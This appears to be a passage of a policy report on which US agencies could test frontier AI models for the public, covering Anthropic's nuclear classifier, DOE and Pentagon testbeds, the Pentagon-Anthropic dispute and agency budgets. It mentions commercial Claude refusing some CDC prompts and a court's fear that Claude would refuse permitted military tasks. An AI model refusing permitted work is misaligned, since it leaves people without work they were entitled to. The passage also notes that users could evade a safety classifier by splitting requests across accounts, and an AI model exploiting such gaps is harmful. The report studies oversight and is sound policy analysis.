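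Anthropic also found that the classifier caught some of the company's own testers, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the testers didn't write their prompts for the classifier. But Anthropic didn't report how many testers it caught or missed. Anthropic also has no easy way to count the real users the classifier misses, because nobody reviews a conversation that no system has flagged. Someone who splits a project into innocent-looking questions, or spreads it over several accounts, may be much harder to catch than a tester who asks directly.

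The scores also don't measure how dangerous Claude is, because the classifier only identifies what a conversation is about. It would flag a request for a bomb design whether Claude's answer was correct or nonsense, and only the NNSA could determine which it was, through its secret red-teaming.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theater. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never saw nuclear secrets.

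Khlaaf is right that a classifier can't be evidence that there was a danger to begin with. But she assumes that a model can't work out a secret from public facts, and people have done so. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. His design makes it reasonable to check whether Claude could produce a workable one, though it doesn't prove that Claude could. Because the NNSA's findings are secret, neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can settle that question in public.

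### What the NNSA's role is now

The Department of Energy says on its *AI* page that the NNSA leads the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. Biden gave the NNSA that job in his 2024 memorandum, which Trump replaced in June 2026. Unless Congress creates a mandatory testing program in the department, the NNSA's position probably depends mostly on its expertise and developers' willingness to work with it.

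Public documents don't make clear how many recent models the NNSA has tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which lists the company's checks before the model's release in July, has sections on chemical, biological and hacking risks but none on nuclear risk. The NNSA may have tested the model in secret, or Anthropic may have relied on earlier work.

The NNSA told the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for replacing old computer systems, that limited AI infrastructure was also preventing it from rapidly evaluating models for nuclear threats. An agency can own some of the world's fastest computers and still lack a secure system that is available when a developer brings in a new model. *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* puts the fund's resulting investment at $28.4 million from December 2025. That money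 also pays for wildfire monitoring and for software that assesses radiation emergencies, so only part of it will go to AI.

### Testing AI for the power grid

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has worked with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office to build two testbeds for AI that helps run the power system. Such AI poses a quite different risk from bomb design.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, an AI testbed, in April 2026. A utility or software vendor can upload a model, such as one that forecasts electricity demand, and then attack it. The user can see how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak private data, and how it performs when something fails. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) stresses that users can compare models to see which is the most robust and by how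 much. Grid operators, research institutions and other qualified organizations can also use the testbed, as FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reported.

Mjölnir mainly tests AI security, because it measures what an attacker can do to a model. Its results could help a utility decide which product to buy, but they wouldn't show the government whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

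Stormbreaker, which followed in July 2026, comes closer to frontier testing. It evaluates language models and AI agents in power systems and in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes ordinary benchmarks for giving different models the same fixed problems. This varies only the model, but performance also depends on the instructions, tools and surroundings.

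A utility that wants an agent to find faults on its network could test it in two ways. In configuration transfer, the utility would keep the model and the task the same, change only the agent's instructions, and see whether it still finds the fault. It could then restore the original instructions and remove one of the agent's tools. In limit discovery, it would make the problem harder step by step until the agent failed. An operator would learn more from that than from a pass mark, because it would know roughly when to stop trusting the agent.

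Users can also run these tests from an attacker's side to see how well an agent could help someone disrupt a power system. This would be useful in pre-deployment testing because general hacking tests may not include the specialized equipment that utilities use. The department has announced what the two testbeds can measure but hasn't published results from either.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has had a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research since 2023. Its researchers study how attackers could exploit or misuse AI in areas including cybersecurity, biometrics and nuclear nonproliferation. This work is closer to Mjölnir than to the NNSA's red-teaming, because much of it concerns AI weaknesses, many of which university researchers also study.

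The laboratories can also help with biological testing. Before 2025, OpenAI worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory and with wet labs, where scientists handle real biological materials, to assess whether its models could help someone create a bioweapon. OpenAI expected this to lead to wider work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. A laboratory with both biologists and AI researchers is a good place for such experiments, but the Energy Department does not control pathogens the way it controls weapons designs.

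### Why the laboratories differ from ordinary agencies

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. For example, a company led by the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a research nonprofit, runs Oak Ridge, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The government owns the sites, pays for the work and sets the mission, while the contractors employ the scientists.

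Because those scientists aren't civil servants, a laboratory can hire them without following federal hiring rules or the government's pay scale. That helps when it needs a machine learning researcher within weeks. The department still controls what contractors can charge for salaries, so a laboratory is unlikely to match what a leading AI company pays, but it can offer unusual computers and problems that nobody else is allowed to work on. New staff may also need a security clearance before they can do classified work, which can use up much of the time saved in hiring.

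The contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC works closely with its government sponsor and can see sensitive government and company information that an ordinary contractor can't. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and can't use its privileged position to compete with private firms. Those rules suit a model tester, since a developer would be reluctant to give an unreleased model to a potential competitor.

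The laboratories also have the computers to run such a model. According to NNSA (2025), the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. It ranked as the 19th fastest supercomputer in the world in August 2025, according to the same source. Seven laboratories have smaller systems set aside for AI research. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes machines for every category of information the department handles, from open science to classified data. A team could develop a test on an open system and then repeat it with classified material elsewhere in the laboratory network.

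The Energy Department makes its testbeds available to several other agencies and works with them on red-teaming. CAISI could therefore run a testing program and use the laboratories only for the parts that need their classified information or computers, without the department taking over all of the testing.

### The laboratories as users and partners of AI companies

The laboratories also want to use AI to speed up their own research, and they depend on some of the companies whose models they would test.

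In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network shared by scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The scientists' work includes studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists at the three laboratories planned to use the models. The national laboratories were already using OpenAI's products for hundreds of applications, according to the NNSA. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* noted that OpenAI also expected its models to support the laboratories' nuclear weapons program.

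Trump has made such partnerships a priority. Under his Genesis Mission, the department has offered $293 million in competitive funding for 26 scientific and technical challenges. In a 2025 law, Congress had separately provided $150 million for the laboratories to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models".

A laboratory might hesitate to criticize a company whose models its scientists use every day, or worry about losing early access to the company's next model. The FFRDC rules discourage conflicts of interest, but they don't remove this one, because the government has told the laboratories to work with the companies.

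The conflict is probably weakest in nuclear testing. If the NNSA found that a model could reveal a weapons design, the danger to its main mission would far outweigh any delay to a research project. A less dramatic finding, such as an agent that sometimes ignores its instructions while analyzing data, would be easier to play down. The partnership also helps testing, because scientists who use a model every day may notice faults that a short evaluation would miss. Having different people do the testing and manage the partnerships would help, as would letting the testers report to someone who isn't responsible for Genesis.

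The laboratories' partnerships with AI companies also create security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks but do much of their AI work in less restricted places. If AI companies work in those places too, a spy who breaks in for commercial secrets might also learn something about nuclear research.

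American officials might then mistake the theft of an AI model for an attempt to scout nuclear systems, and retaliate much more strongly than they would against ordinary industrial espionage. CSIS recognizes that this possibility could deter some attackers. But it is a risky form of deterrence, because it depends on foreign spies knowing where the boundary is and American officials guessing correctly why someone crossed it.

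An attacker could also avoid the laboratories and go after a weaker partner. CSIS gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take data from other targets. The administration planned an American Science Cloud to share scientific data among laboratories, companies and universities, and every new member would be another possible way in. CSIS doesn't cite a breach that began with a laboratory partnership, but it recommends checking the identity of everyone who joins and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

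These concerns apply more to shared research than to testing. To test a model for nuclear risk, the NNSA can bring a copy into a closed system and send out only what its classification officers approve, as it did with the list of indicators for Claude. The developer's staff need no access to the laboratory's data. The laboratory would still have to guard the unreleased models.

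## Can the Pentagon's AI office test models for anyone but the military?

The CDAO could probably run some tests for the public, but it has little reason to. Its job is to get AI to military users quickly, and it tests models to find out whether they suit those users. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that a customer can see a safeguard that protects the public as a defect.

### One model, two tests

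A buyer needs assurance, meaning evidence that a system works for the buyer's own purpose, while the public needs to know what anyone could do with a model.

Suppose the Army wants to plan supply convoys with Heron, the imaginary model that finds software flaws. Army testers would give Heron maps, fuel figures and reports of enemy activity, and compare its plans with those of experienced officers. They would interrupt its network connection to see how well it plans with missing data, and check whether an officer plans better with Heron than without it. If Heron planned well for deserts but badly for mountains, the Army could buy it for use in deserts.

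A public safety tester would try to find out whether Heron could help a stranger break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen, and would have little interest in convoys. She would look for the worst Heron could do rather than measure how it usually performs. She would also test it without its safeguards, as CAISI often does. She couldn't approve it for only one purpose, because she wouldn't know who would use it.

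A refusal can count as a success in one test and a failure in the other. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the prompts concerned dangerous diseases, as seems likely, a public tester might have counted those refusals as successes.

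The military also uses Claude Gov, a separate version of Claude for national security users. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Even a thorough test of Claude Gov would therefore reveal little about how well the commercial version's safeguards work.

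Military and public testing do overlap. Both rely on red-teaming, and a hidden backdoor would worry the Army as much as anyone else. The CDAO's tools could therefore be useful to a public tester, as long as someone outside the CDAO decided what to look for.

### What the CDAO does

The Pentagon formed the CDAO in 2022 by merging several offices, including its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. A department directive makes the CDAO's head the "principal officer responsible for accelerating the adoption" of data and AI across the military, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's study of how the armed services buy AI.

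In February 2024 the Defense Department began a pilot with the company Scale AI to develop a testing framework for the CDAO. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* called the pilot a promising start but found that the department still lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. It recommended adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research.

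The CDAO has had far more money to buy AI. On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military work. The $800 million total is a ceiling, so the department may spend much less.

The CDAO wouldn't explain how it had vetted the four companies' models. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that a defense official would say only that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping. That suggests much of the assessment was to come after the awards.

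Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing. He was happy for staff to experiment with the models, but said operational use required the companies' test results and the government's own ability to test. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, which would let the government examine a model much more closely. Anthropic said it doesn't share its weights.

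Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was more critical, arguing that proper testing usually takes much longer than the department had spent on these contracts and that the models probably wouldn't meet the normal standards for critical military systems. She accepted that some experimental contracts may not need testing first, but said that contracts for "critical national security challenges" do. Her objection is stronger for a model that helps plan operations than for one that summarizes meetings, although she warned that small errors in office work can also end up in military decisions.

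In 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. The office had reported to the deputy secretary of defense, and some analysts feared the move would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that the move had made AI more prominent and let the office work faster.

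Mapes is probably right about the speed. The CDAO has launched GenAI.mil, which gives military personnel access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work. The office plans to add other models and cover every level of classification. But Michael now oversees both the rush to adopt AI and much of its testing, so a tester who wants to delay a model has to persuade the official responsible for delivering it.

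### What the Pentagon required, and what it has shown

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to make the latest models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. Courtney found that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorize software for their networks. Hegseth also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

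Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He included testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The CDAO must report monthly on how quickly it deploys AI in the strategy's main projects. Speed can be worth some risk in a war, when soldiers may be worse off with an old tool than with an imperfect new one. That reasoning doesn't apply to a public safety test, because the people exposed to the risk may not benefit from the model.

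Congress had set two requirements that the board can't waive. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, it told the department to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and develop a framework covering performance standards, testing procedures, security and ethical use. It also gave the department 180 days to write a policy on threats such as jailbreaks and model tampering. The board may, however, be able to waive the department's own testing manual, which requires the government to test AI on data independent of the contractor's training data.

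Even a good test by one military service may not count for much in another. Each service decides how much evidence is enough, including how many trials to run and which attacks to try. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't have to read the Air Force's results. An office that wanted to certify models for the whole country would first need a common standard of evidence, which the armed services don't have.

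The Pentagon has tried to build shared testing equipment. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave companies 13 days to propose an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that gives different models the same tasks under the same conditions and scores their answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reported that the harness had to work with any vendor's models, on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection. It also had to simulate failing networks and run automated attacks on the models.

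Pentagon officials wanted to know whether people and AI working together do better than either alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The answer would describe a military unit's performance, so it would be of little use to a regulator worried about criminals. The test harness could be more widely useful, because CAISI could load it with tests for biological or hacking risks and run them on a classified network.

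The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a winner or published any results from the harness. Public documents also don't make clear whether the assessment team met its June deadline. Outsiders can read many of the Pentagon's requirements for testing AI, but they have almost no results to judge the testing by.

### The cut to independent testing

The military also has a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who doesn't work for the CDAO. The director checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them, and issued the AI testing manual in 2024.

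In 2025 the Pentagon cut the office's staff. Khlaaf said the staff was halved, and she saw the cut as a sign that the department wanted to adopt AI faster, without checks that dated from the 1980s. Having fewer staff could make it harder to follow the manual's rule on independent test data. If a company has trained its model on the questions in a test, a good score may show only that the model has memorized the answers, so staff are needed to prepare new questions.

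Hegseth's later strategy suggests that the department would defend a smaller testing office by arguing that slow approval keeps useful tools from soldiers and that an automated harness would let fewer people run more tests. This argument is reasonable for routine checks, but automation doesn't give testers the independence to report an unwelcome result, and the harness belongs to the part of the Pentagon trying to speed up adoption.

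### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that it forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI systems kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

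The Pentagon didn't treat Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude as a security risk at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the CDAO contract. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

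Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth said that if Anthropic didn't agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally given to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

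Amodei refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government later that month. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

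On August 27 the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation before her, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

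On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

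### Each side's case

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that won't let it do its work. Michael made this argument in a November 20 interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the military's supply chain is full of weapons developers. The restrictions he described are broader than the two that Judge Lin described, so he may have been thinking of the company's earlier or standard terms.

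The appeals court's majority accepted a version of his argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and its contract permitted. The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If a model refuses an order during an operation, it creates a problem for the commander regardless of the developer's motives.

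But this reasoning could apply to almost any developer. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied instead on the company's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and some refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. Every AI company trains its models, and most update them. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect.

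Anthropic says that Congress wrote the law for hostile foreign actors and that the court's majority stretched it to cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law didn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an American news report). Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, unlike a saboteur, who hides what he is doing.

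Anthropic also argues that the designation was punishment for speaking out. Judge Lin agreed, partly because the Pentagon kept negotiating after announcing the ban and told the company "we are very close here". An agency wouldn't usually seek a contract with a company it believed to be a saboteur. The military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, but that is weaker evidence because the military couldn't easily replace a working tool overnight.

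The two sides disagree about whether the Pentagon can penalize a company for insisting on limits. Neither disputes that the Pentagon can choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one.

### When the customer judges the safeguards

The Pentagon's reason for designating Anthropic was not a failed safety test, so the case is only indirect evidence of how the CDAO would behave as a public tester. It still gives developers reason to worry, because Michael, who oversees the CDAO, also negotiated with Amodei over the restrictions and wrote the memorandum justifying the designation. If the CDAO tested models for the public, its testers would be judging developers' safeguards while their boss was bargaining to remove some of them.

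The appeals court counted it against Anthropic that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. An office testing models for the public would treat those restrictions as safeguards and check that they worked. A developer who expected the same office to test its model for both the military and the public might weaken them before the test.

The developer could try to avoid this by offering the military a permissive model and everyone else a more restricted one, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. That works only if a dispute over the military version doesn't affect the company's other business. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with defense contractors would have affected much of it. Judge Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban, which gives developers some protection, but Anthropic had to spend months in court to get it.

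Testers also need developers to be frank about what their models do badly. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is the kind of warning a safety tester should want. The Pentagon was entitled to disagree, but other companies may have learned to keep such doubts to themselves. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's other suppliers had raised similar concerns. That may be because they had none or because they didn't want to lose the business.

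Michael has distinguished the military's needs from the wider danger a model can pose. In May 2026, two months after the designation, he called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and fix software flaws. He said the whole government, not just the Pentagon, was dealing with it.

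## Are money and staff steadier in security agencies?

Funding for the military and for nuclear weapons has been steadier than funding for civilian science, but a small AI testing unit wouldn't automatically get the same stability. Jobs haven't been safe in either security or civilian agencies. Since 2025 the government has dismissed, furloughed or bought out employees at the NNSA and the NSA as well as at NIST. CAISI's main disadvantage is its small size. It gets about $10 million a year, and the White House has twice tried to shrink its parent agency.

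### Why people expect defense money to last

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorization act sets up a program and may state how much it should receive. An appropriations act then provides the money, usually for a fiscal year that begins on October 1. Without an appropriation, an agency can't pay staff to run a program that Congress has authorized.

Defense has an advantage at the first step, authorization. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, so a lawmaker who wants to give the NSA a new duty always has a bill to attach it to. Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would do so and authorize $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June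 2026, but an authorization only permits appropriators to provide that much.

The size of the defense budget also helps. The Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 comes to $1.072 trillion, according to a law firm's analysis, Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). A $10 million team of model testers would take less than a thousandth of 1 percent of that, so funding it would not require cutting a major purchase such as a ship.

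The last reason is that both parties support the military, which makes a deep cut unlikely. But the money can still be late or disputed. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee from January 2027, has criticized the Republican drafts for raising defense spending and leaving "crumbs for everyone else". Four other senators say they won't support even a short-term funding bill unless it stops money for the war with Iran. The defense authorization act was still unfinished on December 3, when Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) appeared.

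### What the budgets show

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists NIST's budget figures for three years, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* lists the NNSA's for its two most recent years. FedScoop reported that CAISI's funding was $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

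| Budget | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | $10 million | $27–28 million |
| NIST, total | $1,157 million | $1,847 million | $854 million |
| NIST, without local projects | $1,157 million | $1,184 million | $854 million |
| NNSA | About $24 billion | $25.4 billion | $32.8 billion |

The CAISI request appears as a range because NIST has given two totals. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million, while Gates and Szakal describe growth from $11 million to $28 million. The difference is probably an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for NIST's AI work as a whole.

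CAISI's $10 million was 0.54 percent of NIST's budget in 2026. That understates CAISI's weight within NIST, because the budget included $663 million that Congress added for local projects it chose, including buildings NIST will never use. Without that money, CAISI's share was 0.84 percent. The same $10 million would have been 0.04 percent of the NNSA's budget.

The difference matters more if the center grows. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. That would have been 0.4 percent of the NNSA's 2026 budget but 8.4 percent of NIST's (excluding the local projects), a large enough share for every other laboratory director at NIST to notice.

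The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget in 2027 while cutting other NIST programs, including quantum research by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and basic measurement science by $52.9 million. The NNSA could expand a testing unit without making similar cuts, since its requested increase of $7.4 billion is about 740 times CAISI's current budget.

The Department of Energy puts that increase at 12 percent rather than 29 when it counts the $3.9 billion the NNSA also had outside its annual funding, from a 2025 budget law. Congress may not approve the full increase either. The House Appropriations Committee approved $27 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *House Appropriations passes energy and water bill* (2026). The Senate draft provides more but isn't law.

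The NSA's budget is secret. The government publishes one total for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the intelligence agencies, and another for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces. It requested $73.4 billion for the first and $28.2 billion for the second for fiscal year 2025, and $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion for 2026. The NSA draws on both programs, but the totals don't show its share or what it spends on the AI Security Center.

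### Does Congress protect civilian science too?

Events in Congress only partly support the assumption that civilian science is easy to cut, which underlies the case for moving AI testing to a security agency. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST (NIST, 2025), and Congress provided more than twice that. Leaders of both parties praised the spending package, which rejected most of the cuts the White House wanted at the science agencies, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

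Lawmakers have protected NIST's total budget better than the laboratory programs that pay its scientists. Almost all of the increase went to local projects, while funding for the laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. For 2027, the House committee would give them $725.4 million, slightly less than even the administration requested. The Senate draft has $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

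CAISI's funding has been steadier than its parent agency's. It received the same sum three years in a row, under two presidents with very different views of AI safety. But its workload has grown. It had agreements with two developers in 2024 and now has five, and models take longer to test as they become more capable.

A security mission doesn't guarantee funding, either. CISA, which helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks, has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by $707 million, according to MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request* explains that almost all of the Energy Department's proposed increase would go to the NNSA, while funding for everything else would fall by 11 percent. The department's cybersecurity office, which worked with Livermore on the Mjölnir and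 Stormbreaker testbeds, would lose 16 percent, though MeriTalk's *DOE Budget Proposal Shifts CESER’s Cyber R&D Toward AI, Cuts Spending* reports that more of its remaining research money would go to AI.

Steady funding goes mostly to weapons and the armed forces. An AI testing unit would benefit from it in the NNSA or the Defense Department, but perhaps not in an office that does defensive work, even though that work is closer to testing.

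Even the Pentagon depends partly on money that may not come again. The administration wanted $350 billion of its 2027 defense budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. That sum included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate Republicans want to move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the annual bill. By late 2026 Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, was saying Congress had run out of time for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. If he is right, the Pentagon will have to find other money for AI infrastructure or build less of it.

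### How a small sum can disappear

A large agency can easily fund a small unit or cut it. The Pentagon can move sums below set thresholds between programs without first asking Congress. Moving $5 million from model testing to a late software project would take half the budget of a testing unit the size of CAISI, and few lawmakers would know. If the money were in the NSA's classified budget, only people with access to those figures could find out.

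CAISI's budget is at least public, but its $10 million is not guaranteed. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of it to CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow the instruction, as long as it spent the difference on other AI research.

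An agency may also fail to spend the money it has. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI and committed only $38.2 million, about three-quarters of it. It carried money over and planned to commit $70 million in 2026. NIST's figures don't give the reason, but vacancies probably explain part of the underspending, since the AI program had 81 authorized positions in 2025 and the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. Extra money would have done little for CAISI that year unless it could also hire.

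The president can also try to cancel money. In a "pocket rescission", he asks Congress to withdraw funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress decides. Murray and Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, consider this illegal and are expected to seek limits on it, according to Akin. A small program without a powerful defender would be more vulnerable to this than a submarine program.

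The NNSA's experience suggests that a large agency budget doesn't always cover AI testing. The NNSA had a budget of about $25 billion when it sought money from the Technology Modernization Fund for the AI infrastructure it needed to evaluate models. The fund's investment, only part of which was for AI, equaled about 0.11 percent of the NNSA's annual budget. The agency may have had good reasons to use the fund, such as getting the money sooner, but it evidently didn't consider the sum small enough to simply absorb into its own budget.

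CAISI used the same fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. The loan is therefore temporarily providing about a third of CAISI's budget.

New military programs can also wait a long time for their own funding. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks and has traditionally shared a leader with the NSA, had dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that this followed years of lead time in the Pentagon and Congress. The command is using the money to try out commercial models and build systems that let its operators switch between them. This funding is for using AI, and there is no sign in it that testing models for the public would have been funded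 any faster.

### Orders that come without money

A president can assign an agency work, but only Congress can fund it. Executive Order 14409 told the NSA to run a classified benchmark and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. It also found that it was unclear what resources there were for technical work such as the benchmark.

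The NSA can probably start the benchmark by reassigning people, which is the best practical argument for a large host. It is thought to employ more than 30,000 people and can move ten experienced hackers, who already have clearances and desks, to a new project within days. CAISI would have to recruit ten people and find the money to pay them.

But staff on loan can be called back. Suppose the NSA assigns ten hackers to test an imaginary model called Heron, and a foreign government then breaks into a defense contractor's network. The director would be right to send some of the hackers to respond. Heron's testing would slow down, but no cut would appear in any budget document.

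To keep the ten permanently, the NSA would need to add them to its budget, which could take more than a year. The president had already sent Congress his 2027 request when he signed the order in June 2026, so unless Congress added the money itself, the next regular chance to ask for it was the 2028 request. That money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. By then Heron's developer might have released several newer models.

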